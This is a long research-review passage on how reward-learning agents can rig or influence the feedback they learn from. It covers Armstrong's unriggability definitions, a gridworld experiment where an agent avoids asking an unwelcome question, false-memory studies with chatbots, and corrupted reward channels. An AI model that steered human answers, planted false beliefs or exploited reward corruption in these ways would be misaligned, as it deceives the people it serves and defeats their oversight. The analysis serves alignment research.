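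Those facts may be peculiar. For the child who thinks all four environments equally likely, one solution assigns these reward functions:

$$\text{BB}: \tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D\qquad \text{DD}: \tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B\qquad \text{BD and DB}: \tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$$

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their functions is R_B, as it should be. But the "right" goal in BB now penalizes the child's success as a doctor, which neither parent suggested.

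If both parents write down their answers beforehand and the child sees both after choosing whom to believe, the child then knows for certain which of the four environments it is in, and averaging over two of them no longer works. The theorem still holds if we add twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets a probability of 1/16, and the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, so what the child expects to see stays the same.

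Armstrong's follow-up, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), gives a friendlier picture. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers. Nothing the child sees will distinguish this story from the ordinary one, because all four histories have the same probabilities in both stories. But in the ghost story, the child has a single fact to learn, which is what the ghost thinks.

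The two stories differ once the child learns something new. The ordinary process is unriggable only because BD and DB happen to be equally likely. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and reads that she would say "banker". BB and BD remain, at 50% each. Asking either parent had been worth 5.5. Asking the father still is, but asking the mother is now worth 10, so the child can rig the outcome by asking her. The ghost's diary would not make the process riggable, because it would shift both parents' expected answers equally. Armstrong concludes that one piece of information is usually enough to make an unriggable but influenceable process riggable. Real learners pick up information all the time, so in practice the stronger property, uninfluenceability, seems to be the one they need.

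### What would have been in the envelope

A general way to make the learning process uninfluenceable is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent. Suppose somebody tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that a person wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent really follows this instruction, the process is uninfluenceable, because the message is already there. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. Armstrong and colleagues change the instruction to refer to the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

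To do this for any learning process, the designer picks a default policy π and defines

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

For each environment μ, the new rule applies the original rule ρ to the histories that the default policy would produce in μ, then averages the conclusions. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, not on what the learner actually does. The learner's actions affect what it learns only by helping it find out which environment it is in.

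If "ask the mother" is the default, banking is right in BB and BD, and medicine is right in DB and DD. The father's answer is then only evidence about what the mother would say. It is perfect evidence if the two are sure to agree and worthless if their answers are independent.

The same approach solves the wording problem from cake or death, where a programmer might answer a plain question differently from a cleverly worded one. If the default is the plain question, the agent gains nothing by asking the clever one unless the reply helps it predict the answer to the plain one. Unlike the indifferent agent, this agent still has an incentive to learn the answer.

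### The experiment

Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts with money directly north of it and a stethoscope directly south. Its father is one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent asks a parent by stepping onto their square, and only the first parent it asks counts. If it asks neither, it stays at 50–50 between the two functions.

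The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to from each state. Each of the 36 states combined one of the twelve squares with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor, or undecided). The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared a standard agent, which believes whichever parent it asks, with a counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to walk straight to the mother. They also used the mother's answer as the correct one when scoring both agents.

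| Prior | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD for certain | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| DD for certain | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four equally likely | asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| BB or DD, half each | asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

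In the first row, both agents end up with the money. The counterfactual agent knows what the mother would say and goes straight north, which takes one turn. The standard agent must first spend four turns walking to her and back, because its rule makes it certain about banking only after it hears her answer. Going north without asking would leave it at 50–50 and score only 4.9 by its own count. The detour is worse under both the banker function and the doctor function, so this is a sacrifice with certainty.

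The second row shows the more worrying failure. Both parents would say "doctor". If the standard agent asked its father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would score 0.7. If it asks nobody, half of its goal is still banking, so taking the money scores 5, minus the penalty for one turn. It therefore avoids the question and takes the money, which is worth nothing under the goal both parents would have given it. Here the agent can rig the process just by not asking, even though its parents agree.

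When all four environments are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Asking him saves two turns, worth 0.2 points by the agent's own count. But half the time his answer differs from the mother's, and the agent then scores −0.3 by her standard. When the parents agree, it scores 9.7 or 0.7, so its average across the four environments is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask the mother, and its expected score is 5.0, only 0.1 better than guessing.

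The gap between 2.45 and 5.0 is weaker evidence than the refusal to ask or the pointless detour, because it depends on the decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer had been the default, the standard agent would have looked perfect in that row. The refusal to ask doesn't depend on that choice because both parents say the same thing, and the detour doesn't because it is worse under both reward functions.

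The world is also small enough to work out the best policies on paper, so the experiment mostly confirms that ordinary trial and error finds them. That result is still useful because Q-learning doesn't build a model of the parents or plan a deception. The standard agent learned to avoid an unwelcome answer just because avoiding it had scored better in training. The experiment doesn't show how often learning rules in real products let an agent steer the answers it learns from.

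### The price of the repair

Someone has to choose a counterfactual learner's default policy, and everything the learner later values depends on that choice. The learner also has to estimate what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. In the grid this means choosing among four possibilities, whereas in real life it means predicting a person's behavior. If the process is "ask a parent", the designer also has to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem aside as far beyond their scope.

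They also point out that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. If the designers can change how the agent learns after seeing how it is doing, then the agent's behaviour affects what they change, and so affects what it ends up valuing. To make the process unriggable, designers therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. This is awkward, because the agent was meant to learn values that nobody could write down properly beforehand. They end by asking whether some compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

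By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls it "clearly not optimal" to fix a stand-in for the true reward function before the agent starts. It suggests that the agent should keep updating its reward function by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of and by taking feedback on the behavior the designer observes. A counterfactual learner can do some of this, because it fixes the rule for interpreting answers but leaves the reward function open, so it can keep asking questions indefinitely. But it can't easily adapt if the designer watches it act and decides that the rule itself was a mistake.

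*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible objectives for an AI whose user's preferences change, and three of them correspond closely to the three envelopes. Scoring the AI by the user's initial preferences is like using the envelope from an hour ago. In the paper's example, an AI can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. If Bob already believes them when the AI learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep him believing them, even if he later drifts away from them and would rather be left alone. Scoring the AI by the user's final preferences is like using the envelope that has yet to be filled, and it leaves the AI free to manipulate the user.

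Their version of the counterfactual envelope judges the AI by the preferences the user would have had if it had done nothing. This lets people change their minds naturally, but it gives up any improvement in their preferences that the AI might have helped them make. It can also still reward the AI for influencing the user, even though the AI can't change the preferences it is judged by. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy, and left to himself he never pursues it. An AI judged by the preferences he would have had without it pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate the life.

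They try forbidding that too, by allowing only policies under which the user's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy left is to do nothing. All eight objectives either allow bad influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use. They also note that the comparison assumes a well-defined policy of inaction. That assumption seems reasonable for a machine nobody has switched on yet, but less so for an assistant that people have relied on for years.

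### Objections to the definitions

Koen Holtman, who has written on designs for safe agents, thinks this line of mathematics is probably a dead end. In a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, he describes a process that concludes with probability 1 that the right reward function counts how often the human teacher smiles. No action can change that conclusion, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

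The paper partly answers this in a footnote that limits its scope to whether a learning process is bad, not whether the reward function or the behaviour is flawed. Holtman's agent has a bad reward function and learns nothing. But he objects that the word "uninfluenceable" implies more than the mathematics guarantees, and he seems to be right. The definition prevents the learner's actions from influencing its conclusion but still allows them to influence the teacher's mind. Holtman would add constraints that treat that mind separately from the rest of the environment.

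Holtman also worries about a learner whose prior rules out any influence over the reward function when the learner plainly has some. Such a prior might have to rest on strange assumptions, with unsafe or wasteful results. He looked for a toy example that would clarify the point but couldn't find one. The ghost and the twelve impossible environments are perhaps examples of such assumptions, although the learner's predictions remain correct in those cases.

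In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah objects that the fault lies in training the part of the system that acts while leaving the part that updates its beliefs unchanged, so that the first learns to manipulate the second. For example, a robot might infer that Alice likes whatever she eats. Because apples are easier for it to grip than bananas, it throws the bananas away, watches her eat an apple, and concludes that she likes apples. Alice does prefer apples, but the robot would have done the same if she had preferred bananas. Shah would train both parts together, as in an assistance game, where a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows. An AI that plays this game optimally looks for the most informative actions, because better information helps it score higher on the true reward function. He adds that a wrong prior or update rule within the game would still lead to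 bad results.

Armstrong had replied to an earlier form of this argument in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, where he denied that one part of the AI has to trick another. Suppose the whole system correctly predicts that a person asked about heroin will refuse it, and that a person forced to take it will then want more. One reward function fits both facts: "no heroin if asked first, heroin if forced first". Every part of the AI can use this function and calculate that forcing the drug on people best satisfies it. Shah accepted that this was a real problem but didn't count it as rigging, because the AI would be maximising a complicated fixed reward, not manipulating its learning process.

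If Shah's classification is right, the example is a problem for the definitions as well as for assistance games, because a process could meet the definition of unriggability and still lead to the forced injection, much as Holtman's does.

Later work on assistance games supports part of Armstrong's worry. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that the AI can have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes if the human follows the Boltzmann model, a standard model of imperfect choice in which people usually, but not always, pick the better option. An AI that shares the human's goal can therefore still have a reason to interfere with the human's evidence, although this is different from rigging a reward function.

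Armstrong concluded that the AI needs assumptions that connect what people do to what they want, and that these must include human judgements about influence. He compares the heroin with the case of someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't mind an AI that gently talked that person into eating them. He thinks arguing and forcing might be almost the same thing for a sufficiently powerful AI.

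## How a question can change the answer it gets

An AI that talks someone into strawberries, or forces heroin on them, changes what that person wants. Most ways of steering an answer have less effect on the person, and may change only what they say or only what reaches the learning algorithm. The table lists six ways an AI can steer an answer, each with an invented example from the booking assistant.

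| Route | What the assistant might do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | Ask about wasting money before asking about wasting time | The answer |
| Options | Offer the early bus and the late bus, but no train | The answer |
| Background | Mention the train's delays and leave out the bus's | The user's belief about the trips, then the answer |
| Gloss on a technical question | Explain "cost outweighs time in every case" as "I like to save money" | What the learner takes the answer to mean |
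| Persuasion | Talk the user, over months, into enjoying night buses | A belief or a value, then the answer |
| Tampering | Send a question that crashes the form, so that it stores a default reply | Only the record |

This difference determines whether asking again would help. If only the answer has changed, a plain question next week should bring out the user's real view. If a belief or a value has changed, the plain question will get the altered answer again, because the user now sincerely holds that view.

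### Wording and order

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. The question used "hit" for nine students and one of four other verbs for the rest.

| Verb | Mean estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
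| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

The verb affected the students' estimates more than the real speed did. Four films showed staged crashes at known speeds. On average, the students estimated 37.7 mph for the 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two 40 mph crashes. Loftus and Palmer gave two possible explanations. If a student was unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph, the verb might bias the choice, which would change only the answer. Or the verb might change how the student remembers the crash.

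Survey researchers have found similar effects on attitudes. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) provides data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) describes an order effect in a national survey that asked whether all young people should have to give the country a year of service. When interviewers asked about men first, 43.4% strongly favoured the idea for men, compared with 33.1% when they asked about women first. Most or all of the difference came from people who opposed service for women. After saying no for women, they seem to have felt that fairness required the same answer for men.

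In Armstrong's cake-or-death problem, raising the chance of the convenient answer by that much adds about 0.2 to the agent's score. Here the agent could produce the same shift by swapping two honest questions, and a filter that checked questions one at a time would pass both.

It is hard to say which percentage is the real one, since neither question order is obviously neutral. People who care about both conscription and fairness may answer based on whichever one the previous question brought to mind, so the results could differ between the two versions of the survey even if people's values hadn't changed.

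Averages can also hide much of the effect. In Smith's data, asking about government spending first made most people less likely to object to their taxes, but made the people most hostile to spending more likely to object. An AI that remembers a user's earlier replies could pick the order that works on that user, while the average over all users hardly changed. Smith also found large effects in the middle of his scales. He suspected that many people there had no fixed view, though he called this explanation plausible but unproven. If he is right, wording matters most when users have no fixed view, which is also when a value learner most needs to ask.

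Schuman and Presser wrote that the effects of question order "can be very large and are difficult to predict". Smith found that people reported more general happiness after a question about their marriage, but noted that Schuman and Presser got a conflicting result from a similar experiment. A designer therefore can't prevent these effects just by forbidding certain question orders.

### Options, background and glosses

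A closed question allows only the answers on its list. If the assistant offers two buses, a user who wants the train has to pick a bus, and the assistant doesn't learn about the train. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a 2025 review of AI systems that interview people by voice, describes a mild version of this, in which someone answers "Liberal" when the choices are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal", and the interviewer can ask again. The final record is then more precise than the answer the person first gave.

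Child psychologists have long worried about closed questions. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) used simulated children whose replies are based on research on real children. If an interviewer asks "Did your dad hurt you?", the simulated child may say yes even if its father did nothing. An invitation such as "Tell me what happened" doesn't carry that risk in the simulation.

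The background an AI gives before a question can change the answer by changing what the user believes about the options. An AI usually has to explain a choice before asking about it, and it decides what to mention. A user who cares about punctuality and hears only about the train's delays will sincerely choose the bus. The user's values haven't changed, but the answer reflects a distorted picture of the options. A question can also contain false background. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, asked people who had watched a video of a robbery about a camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, so a witness who answers either yes or no implicitly accepts the false claim that there was a car.

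Questions that are too technical for the user to read need an explanation. In Kosoy's 2019 design, the AI attaches one in ordinary words to each formal question, and the user judges whether it is accurate before answering. If the explanation is misleading, the user can truthfully answer a different question from the formal one. The user's values and beliefs about the world don't change, but the AI misinterprets the answer.

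People can misread a question even when nobody means to mislead them. Schuman and Presser found that fewer people approved of abortion in general if they had first answered a question about abortion in cases of birth defects. Schuman and Presser thought people set birth defects aside when answering the general question because they had already dealt with that case. Smith pointed out that support also fell among people who opposed abortion for birth defects and so had nothing to set aside. He suggested, among other explanations, that the earlier question changes what people take the later one to mean. The general question seems to cover many possible reasons when heard alone, but only not wanting another child when heard after the specific one. A record of the general question's exact words would not show this difference, because the words are the same in both cases.

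### Changed memories and beliefs

To find out whether the verb had altered memory, Loftus and Palmer showed a film of a multiple-car accident to another 150 students. They asked 50 of them about the cars' speed using the verb "smashed", asked 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all the students answered ten new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

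Everyone got the same question about glass, so its wording can't explain the difference between the groups' answers. Higher speed estimates explain only part of it. Among students who had guessed between 6 and 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the verb had merged with the memory of the film. But a student who only remembered the word "smashed" and inferred that there was glass would give the same answer, so the evidence is stronger for a changed belief than for a changed memory. Either change is equally bad for a value learner, because neutral wording a week later didn't undo the effect.

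Fifty years later, Elizabeth Loftus joined Chan and colleagues to test the same effect with a chatbot. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and split them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to the final test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One of these groups answered in a survey, another with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the third with a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on each reply. The test measured how many of the five false details people accepted, and 194 of the participants took it again a week later.

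| Group | False details accepted at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions in the survey raised the rate by 10.8 points over having no interview. Asking them in a chat added another 5.2 points, which could easily be chance, and the GPT-4 chatbot's comments added 9.6 more. Chan and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to back up false answers and add details. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from the chatbot's comments on people's answers. A system that only asks questions couldn't make those comments, but it could still put the same confirmation into its next question.

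False memories nearly doubled in a week in the group without an interview. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confuse what they saw with later suggestions or their own imagination. This group had encountered the false details only in the test questions, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so the test may have created some of the false memories it was meant to count. The GPT-4 group's lead over this group also shrank, from 25.6 points to 16.4.

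The same laboratory later tested background material. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary, some discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and some did neither. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false recollections than the misleading summary. The MIT Media Lab describes another experiment in which people who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as people who saw the unedited originals.

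PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the chat experiment tested recall immediately, and that the article participants read had no personal relevance to them. They also had no other source to check it against. Misremembering a stranger's robbery or a news article has no consequences for a participant. People may be harder to mislead about things they know well, such as how they like to travel, but a value learner would also have to ask about things they have never considered.

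*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) deals with beliefs that people hold more firmly. In its four studies, chatbots argued for conspiracy theories, and the median conversation lasted between 5 and 10 minutes. In the last study, the models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation and the participants about 120. A new chatbot then rebutted the false claims. An AI has much less room to persuade than these chatbots had if it can send only one-line questions, but it has plenty if it may explain its questions at length.

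People are harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports this effect in a group of about 500 people who were told the chatbot's purpose. Labelling the chatbot as an AI could tell people little, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew it was one. A value learner presents its questions as a way to gather information, so its users have less reason to be on guard.

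Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined real conversations in which users had formed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. These users had far more at stake than a participant who misremembers a robbery. About 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the conversations significantly better than one that left out the chatbots' influence on users. The better fit doesn't establish cause, because something else, such as an episode of illness, could affect both sides of the conversation.

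### Changed values

None of these experiments measures a change in what somebody values. In the memory experiments, researchers can count the mistakes because a film records what happened. No such record exists for checking a stated preference. If a user says "train" in March and "bus" in June, the assistant may have manipulated the user, or the user may have tried the bus and liked it. A designer has to decide which influences are acceptable before calling either answer invalid.

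The surveys come closest to measuring a change in values, since they ask what people think should happen, but they record only one answer per person, minutes after the earlier question. They don't show whether a person who turned against national service in the interview still opposed it the next day. A lasting change in values would probably take months of contact, and the laboratory conversations lasted minutes.

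### Tampering with the record

Tampering can change the recorded answer without affecting the person. The user may say "train" and still want the train while the system stores "bus". An experiment on people can't measure this, because the weakness is in the software or hardware. If anyone notices the error, it is easier to repair than a changed belief, because somebody can ask the user again through a different channel. Asking again through the same faulty channel would appear to confirm the wrong answer.

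### Do AI interviewers ask leading questions?

Järvilehto and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a short set of rules, including never to ask leading questions, and had it conduct 16 interviews with the simulated children. It averaged 8.69 questions per interview of the kinds that experts recommend and 17.69 of the kinds they advise against. Professionals who had trained on the simulation averaged 18.75 recommended questions and 6.81 that experts advise against.

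The questions that experts advise against include long, repeated and off-topic ones, so the 17.69 isn't a count of leading questions. GPT-4 repeatedly went off topic. When a child mentioned the film *Madagascar*, it asked how the child felt when watching it, and the conversation moved on to penguins. GPT-4 drew out 0.38 false details per interview, compared with 0.94 for the trained professionals, though the difference could be due to chance. It also drew out far fewer true details, 1.56 compared with 5.38.

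In a separate task, GPT-4 wrote the next question for short excerpts from interviews. Its questions offered the child an answer to accept or reject 3.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% for 60 psychologists' questions. The model could write a good question when given one excerpt at a time, but it didn't follow its rules throughout a conversation with a reluctant child. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better. The set-up didn't reward the model for getting particular answers, so its faults came from poor interviewing.

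Other studies of AI interviewers mostly measure how much people say. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a person or a small language model. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text. Rogers and Carlsen judged the interviews by exposure, specificity and relevance, but an answer can be specific and relevant even if the question suggested it.

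Fixed questionnaires look safer than questions an AI writes itself. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, none of the three studies of AI voice interviewers available in 2025 reported that a system had made up questions or answer choices, or had asked questions out of order. It remains unclear how good AI interviewers' follow-up questions are, which the systems have to write themselves.

Assistants that ask about preferences before giving advice are closer still to value learning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment on such clarifying questions. GPT-5 wrote 54 candidate questions for 18 decisions, and two researchers rated them to choose the best one for each decision. This screening suits a study of how people react to good questions, but it removes the questions that a value learner might pick for itself.

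### Leading questions that nobody planned

In nearly all these experiments, a person wrote the misleading question or told a model to mislead. A system can also arrive at a leading wording by trial and error, without modelling the people it asks. Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, in *Adaptive Experimental Design* (2021), show how this can happen with Thompson sampling, a method businesses use widely. To find the most popular wording for a ballot measure, they paid 1,000 people online a dollar each to say how they would vote.

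The algorithm starts with no opinion about the wordings. Once $s_k$ people have said yes to wording *k* and $f_k$ have said no, its estimate of that wording's approval rate $\theta_k$ follows the distribution

$$\theta_k \sim \text{Beta}(1+s_k,\ 1+f_k)$$

The AI shows the next person each wording with a probability equal to the chance that this wording has the highest approval rate. Suppose there are two wordings, A and B, and the only evidence is one yes to A and one no to B. The chance that A has the higher approval rate is already 5/6, so the next person sees A with that probability.

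For a right-to-work law, which stops employers from making union membership a condition of a job, the researchers tested four texts in two versions each. The winning text began with a promise to protect "life, liberty, or property" before turning to unions. Its second sentence closely resembled the start of one of the losing texts, and the promise is already in the US Constitution. The algorithm eventually showed one version of the winning text to 721 people, and the researchers' weighted estimate of support was 92.6%. The algorithm only counted the people who said yes and had no model of liberty, unions or persuasion.

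This is only weak evidence that wording changed anyone's vote. The texts differed in content as well as style, and differences this large could arise by chance about 20% of the time if wording had no effect. The test also has little power to detect an effect when most people see the same text. For raising the minimum wage, the algorithm found no clear winner among ten texts. *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design* corrects support for the leading text from 89.5% to 86.5%.

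An algorithm that counted convenient answers instead of votes would favour leading questions in the same way. It could find that a particular order, a short list of options or a one-sided explanation works without representing why. It could even exploit a bug. If one question made the form store its default reply, and that reply scored well, the algorithm would keep asking it. Tailoring questions to individuals takes more information, but a user's earlier replies would be enough, and Offer-Westort and colleagues note that Thompson sampling can also take account of context.

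A search over eight texts with a thousand people is small. When the researchers simulated the right-to-work experiment, taking the measured approval rates as the true ones, the algorithm picked the best text 65% of the time, compared with 58% for showing every text equally often. With millions of users, it would detect much smaller differences between texts, and a system that wrote its own questions wouldn't be limited to texts written by people. Such a system could therefore find larger effects than those measured so far.

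## Building distrust of some answers into the prior

An AI that can predict how much a leading question will influence the answer can also infer that the answer is weak evidence of the person's values. Kosoy's defence against perverse incentives is a prior that makes the AI draw this inference.

In such a prior, each hypothesis covers corruption as well as the world and the user's values. Its corruption model is an account of when answers stop reflecting what the user values. Suppose the booking assistant's money and time hypotheses both predict that 95% of users will say yes to its leading question about wasting half the night on a bus. Bayes' rule then gives

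$$P(\text{time}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{0.4\times0.95}{0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.95}=0.4$$

The 95% cancels out, so the assistant's estimate stays at 40%. The same happens with any answer that is equally likely under the AI's model no matter what the user values, such as the default reply from a crashed form.

The assistant that jumped to 75% was in effect using two models of the user. It used an accurate model to predict that the leading question would produce a yes, but interpreted that yes with a model that fitted only neutral questions. The defence is to use the same model for both steps.

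### Cake or death with a single model

In Armstrong's problem, the agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it gives each a 50% chance of being right. It expects 1.5 points if it asks nothing and 2 if it asks an honest question. Suppose a leading question gets an honest answer with probability *v*, and otherwise the programmer says "death" regardless of which is right.

The programmer says "cake" only if cake is right and the answer is honest, which has probability *v*/2. The agent is then certain, bakes the cake and scores 1. The programmer says "death" the rest of the time, with probability 1 − *v*/2. Since the programmer always says "death" when death is right, the chance that it is right after that answer is

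$$P(\text{death is right}\mid\text{"death"})=\frac{1/2}{1-v/2}=\frac{1}{2-v}$$

Three deaths are still the agent's best choice at that point, with an expected score of 3/(2 − *v*). The leading question is therefore worth

$$\frac v2\times1+\Big(1-\frac v2\Big)\times\frac{3}{2-v}=1.5+0.5v$$

An agent that believes every reply values the same question at 3 − *v*.

| Chance of an honest answer (*v*) | Value if the agent believes every reply | Value with a single model |
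|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent with a single model gains whenever honesty increases, unlike the believing agent, which gains whenever it decreases. For the agent with a single model, asking Gory Gertrude is worth 1.5, the same as not asking, because she would say "death" in any case.

A question is worth at most 2 to this agent, because if it were certain to learn the truth, it would expect 1 point half the time and 3 points the other half. A free question is worth at least 1.5, because the agent can always ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites the classic theorem behind this lower limit, that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker.

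So the agent no longer has an incentive to rig the answer. The learning process is also uninfluenceable, as long as the programmer's real preference is a fact that no question can change. But the values in the table are the agent's own expectations, which are accurate only if its corruption model is. Suppose the agent believes that *v* is 1 when *v* is really 0. It then values the leading question at 2, the same as the honest one, and will choose the leading question if asking it takes slightly less effort. The programmer will answer "death", and the agent will cause three deaths, whatever the programmer wanted.

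A search over many questions tends to find errors of this kind, even though the agent isn't looking for them. Real questions are rarely perfectly informative, so one that the agent overrates can easily rank highest.

### Answers alone can't reveal which answers are false

An agent may be unable to learn *v* from experience. Suppose it asks a hundred questions and gets the answer "death" every time. The programmer may want deaths and be answering honestly, or may want cake while the channel turns every answer into "death". Both hypotheses predict the same hundred replies, so the agent's relative confidence in them stays the same as in its prior.

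*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of this. The agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function determines the reward the agent observes in each state, which may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there.

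Suppose any true reward function can occur with any corruption function. Then every policy π has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy:

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\max_{\check\pi}\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of worlds the agent might be in. The proof pairs each world with one in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so a policy that does well in one world does badly in the other. The robot can't guarantee a good result by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

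Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Their next result is more troubling for Kosoy's defence. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, an agent that uses observed rewards purely as evidence about true ones, much as Kosoy's would use answers, has a worst-case average loss per step that approaches 1 − 1/*n*. Here *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with ten such states the loss approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1.

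Two corrupt states are enough to cause this. The agent explores, then settles in the state that its prior and its observations favour. In the bad world, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst has the highest. The agent never discovers the mistake, because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state.

The figure of 1.5 + 0.5*v* is an average over the agent's own prior, whereas the theorem concerns whichever world is worst for the agent, so the two are consistent. An agent whose prior matches the real frequency of corruption will do well on average, but it can't get that prior from the answers it is trying to check.

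#### A second view of the same thing

Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent information about a state from outside that state, which they call decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), as observed, or they could be (0, 0) or (1, 1), since one corrupt state could account for either difference. If the agent can observe both rewards from each state and sees (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other combination would require both states to be corrupt.

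Suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if at most one state is corrupt, three states are enough.

For a question channel, this would mean asking about the same preference under different conditions. The booking assistant could ask about night buses in the morning as well as at the end of a long questionnaire, or a person could ask the user in the designers' office. Everitt and colleagues think stories are a promising source because they are available in many states and can describe almost any state. They also think careful human evaluations are promising, because a supervisor can evaluate a situation while the agent is safely back in the laboratory.

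The majority vote works better when a sensor is faulty than when the assistant has talked the user into liking night buses. In the second case, nearly every vantage point is corrupt, so the vote gives the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues restrict the result mainly to sensory errors and say that other kinds of corruption probably need different assumptions. They also assume in their proof that there are no traps, and their agent explores all the states at random, including the corrupt ones. Random exploration is a poor way to study questions that might permanently change the person answering them.

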